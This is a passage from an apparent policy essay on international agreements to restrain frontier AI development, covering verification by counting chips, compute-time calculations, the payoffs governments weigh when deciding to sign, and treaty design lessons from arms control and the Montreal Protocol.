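Training a frontier model is easier to detect than a drone's software because it takes many specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Governments can see these buildings by satellite, and only a handful of companies make the chips.

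| | Data centres | Weapon software |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? | Usually, at frontier scale | No |
| How fast could a cheat act? | Slowly if it has to build, quickly if the chips are already there | As fast as a software update |
| Can inspectors tell allowed from forbidden use? | Only with access to what the chips are doing | Not reliably |
| What might they learn by accident? | Model designs and customers' data | How the weapon finds its targets |

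Suppose that training a frontier model takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and that one chip usefully performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. Training would take about nine and a half months at a site with 100,000 chips, but almost eight years at a secret site with 10,000. If counting chips made a government confident of finding every site with more than 10,000, it would have little to fear from the sites it missed.

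That confidence would not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds each year, the time the hidden site needs to train such a model would fall to about two years and eight months after one year, and to less than eleven months after two. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, or governments would have to limit efficiency research too, which is far harder to check.

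Inspectors who count chips also cannot tell what the chips are being used for. A company may use the same data center to train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A treaty that capped the total number of chips would not require this information, but it would restrict ordinary businesses along with risky experiments. If it capped only training, inspectors would have to see inside the data center, where they might learn a company's most valuable secrets, and states would again face the full transparency–security trade-off.

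How quickly a country could break an agreement also depends on what it has already built. A country without large data centres would need years to cheat, just as a country without shipyards once needed years to build battleships. The United States and China already have large data centres, so either could resume forbidden training within days. Checks on both countries would therefore have to run continuously.

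### The decision to sign, when the race itself is dangerous

In the earlier signing example, a kept treaty was worth 10, being cheated cost 20 and having no treaty was worth 0, so a state needed a 2/3 chance that its rival would comply. An unrestrained race in frontier AI might be worse than nothing, because either side could lose control of what it builds. Suppose it costs each side 5. A state should then sign if

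10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > −5

which is true when *p* is above 1/2. A government that distrusts its rival enough to refuse a weapons treaty might sign this one.

The change is even larger when the treaty includes checks. As before, checks that expose only cheating reduce the loss from being cheated to 5, and checks that also expose secrets make the inspected state lose 6 either way. The table shows how likely compliance would have to be before a state signed.

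| What an unrestrained race is worth to each side | No checks | Checks that reveal only cheating | Checks that also expose secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain of 5 | 83% | 67% | Would never sign |
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| A loss of 5 | 50% | Any chance at all | 40% |

Intrusive inspections made signing harder in the earlier example, but they make it easier when the loss from the race is 5. The effect reverses at a loss of 2. Governments that feared the race even slightly would therefore have a reason to accept inspections that they would refuse for weapons.

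These numbers also depend on the assumption that falling behind is a disaster. Stefan Bauschard, a commentator on AI and education, questions this in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If the loss from being cheated were 8 instead of 20, the chance of compliance needed for an agreement without checks would fall to 44 per cent, or to 17 per cent with a costly race.

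The strongest sign that a government sees the AI race as a loss would be slowing its own developers without waiting for a rival to do the same, because a country that fears its own labs gains from caution whatever others do. Paying for verification research or letting foreign experts test a national model would be weaker signs. A change of policy after an accident would also count, especially if officials named the accident as the reason.

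There is little such evidence so far. OpenAI chose on its own to pause its model training after the July incident, and the White House accord two months later was voluntary. The phrase "almost completely good" does not suggest that the speaker considers the race harmful. Chip controls look like an attempt to win the race, though Amodei defends them as compatible with caution. A government might hide its fear because a rival who knew of it could hold out for better terms, so public statements may understate official fear. The September incident channel suggests that there is at least some.

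### What is different about frontier AI

Far fewer organisations build frontier AI than military AI. Six firms signed the White House accord, while more than 1,500 organisations won AI-related contracts from the Chinese military in two years. Having few developers makes an agreement easier to reach and enforce, at least until cheaper training lets others catch up.

Those developers are mostly private companies, which can make and abandon commitments faster than any parliament. Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty takes a state at least six months, but a company can drop a voluntary promise within a day. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so companies that want a joint limit may need a government to authorise it. This is one practical reason for the July letter's appeal to Washington.

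A country that held back frontier AI might lose new medicines, research and growth as well as military capability, which makes limits harder to accept than those on a weapon with no civilian use. Xi told the Shenzhen meeting that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Voters may also notice if a better model arrives a year late, whereas they would not miss cluster bombs.

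The danger to the builder, by contrast, is a reason to agree to limits. Armies rarely want a weapon that might harm its owner. The makers of frontier AI badly want it but also have some reason to fear it. Altman said that the July breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and later that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden".

### Are weapons talks a poor guide?

One could argue that the record of the weapons talks is irrelevant to frontier AI. An agreement on frontier AI could begin with two governments and fewer than a dozen companies, far fewer parties than the GGE has to satisfy. The CCW also deals with harm that a state does to its enemies, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone, including the country that caused it.

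On this view, the better precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, which were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, and the damage spread beyond the countries that produced them. Governments agreed within a few years and later tightened the limits several times.

The objection is right about the forum, and the GGE's slow progress doesn't predict how talks between Washington and Beijing would go. But the ozone comparison also has an important flaw, because no country expected refrigerants to help it win a war, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. American officials describe AI as a contest their country must win, and nobody has a substitute for a more capable model. The weapons record is still the better guide to how rival governments behave when they think a technology could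 give them power over each other. Their officials already use language similar to that of the weapons talks, as Bessent's two versions of human involvement show.

### Four design choices

Negotiators should finish definitions before signing an agreement, but they need not do so before talks begin. China has demanded definitions first in the weapons talks, which still have not produced a treaty. SALT I left "heavy" missiles undefined, which led to a seven-year argument. The delegates who banned blinding lasers did better by settling their disputed phrase during the negotiations. Definitions for frontier AI will also need regular revision, as OpenAI assumes in its idea of evolving limits. The dispute over perplexity is encouraging here because Anthropic answered a proposed measure with its own data.

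The cluster munitions treaty is strong, but the largest stockpilers stayed out. A similar gap would be worse for frontier AI, because an agreement without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading developers. Amodei proposes starting with democratic governments and industry, and also pursuing coordination with China. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two countries decide together which safety concerns are urgent. The record favours a small founding group that includes both. Allies that make chips or chipmaking machines, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could join soon after, since their exports would help enforce any limit on hardware.

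An agreement could set limits that start only when certain other states join, so that each government could sign knowing it would not be bound alone. This would also replace a vague condition such as "when conditions are ripe" with one that everyone can check. The choice of condition affects whether a treaty ever takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven states, provided that they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled, and it took effect in 1989. For AI, the equivalent might be a share of the world's advanced chips, high enough to require both the United States and China but not every smaller owner. Such a condition protects a state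 from rivals that stay outside the agreement, but not from a rival that joins and cheats.

Governments could agree on checks before limits, as the July letter's signatories asked. This would let them cooperate without first deciding how much AI is too much. Tools that could count chips or confirm the size of a training run without revealing the model would move a state from the last column of the table towards the middle one. But a government that wanted no limits could fund research on checks for years and always find them imperfect, making verification another precondition that is never met. A fixed date for deciding whether the checks are good enough would make that harder.

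The incident channel agreed in September could be a start, and the private commission set up under SALT I is a useful model for it. A channel that only passes on warnings about accidents would help in an emergency. If each government could also use it to ask what the other was training, and expect an answer, both would get some practice in checking each other before either had accepted a limit.
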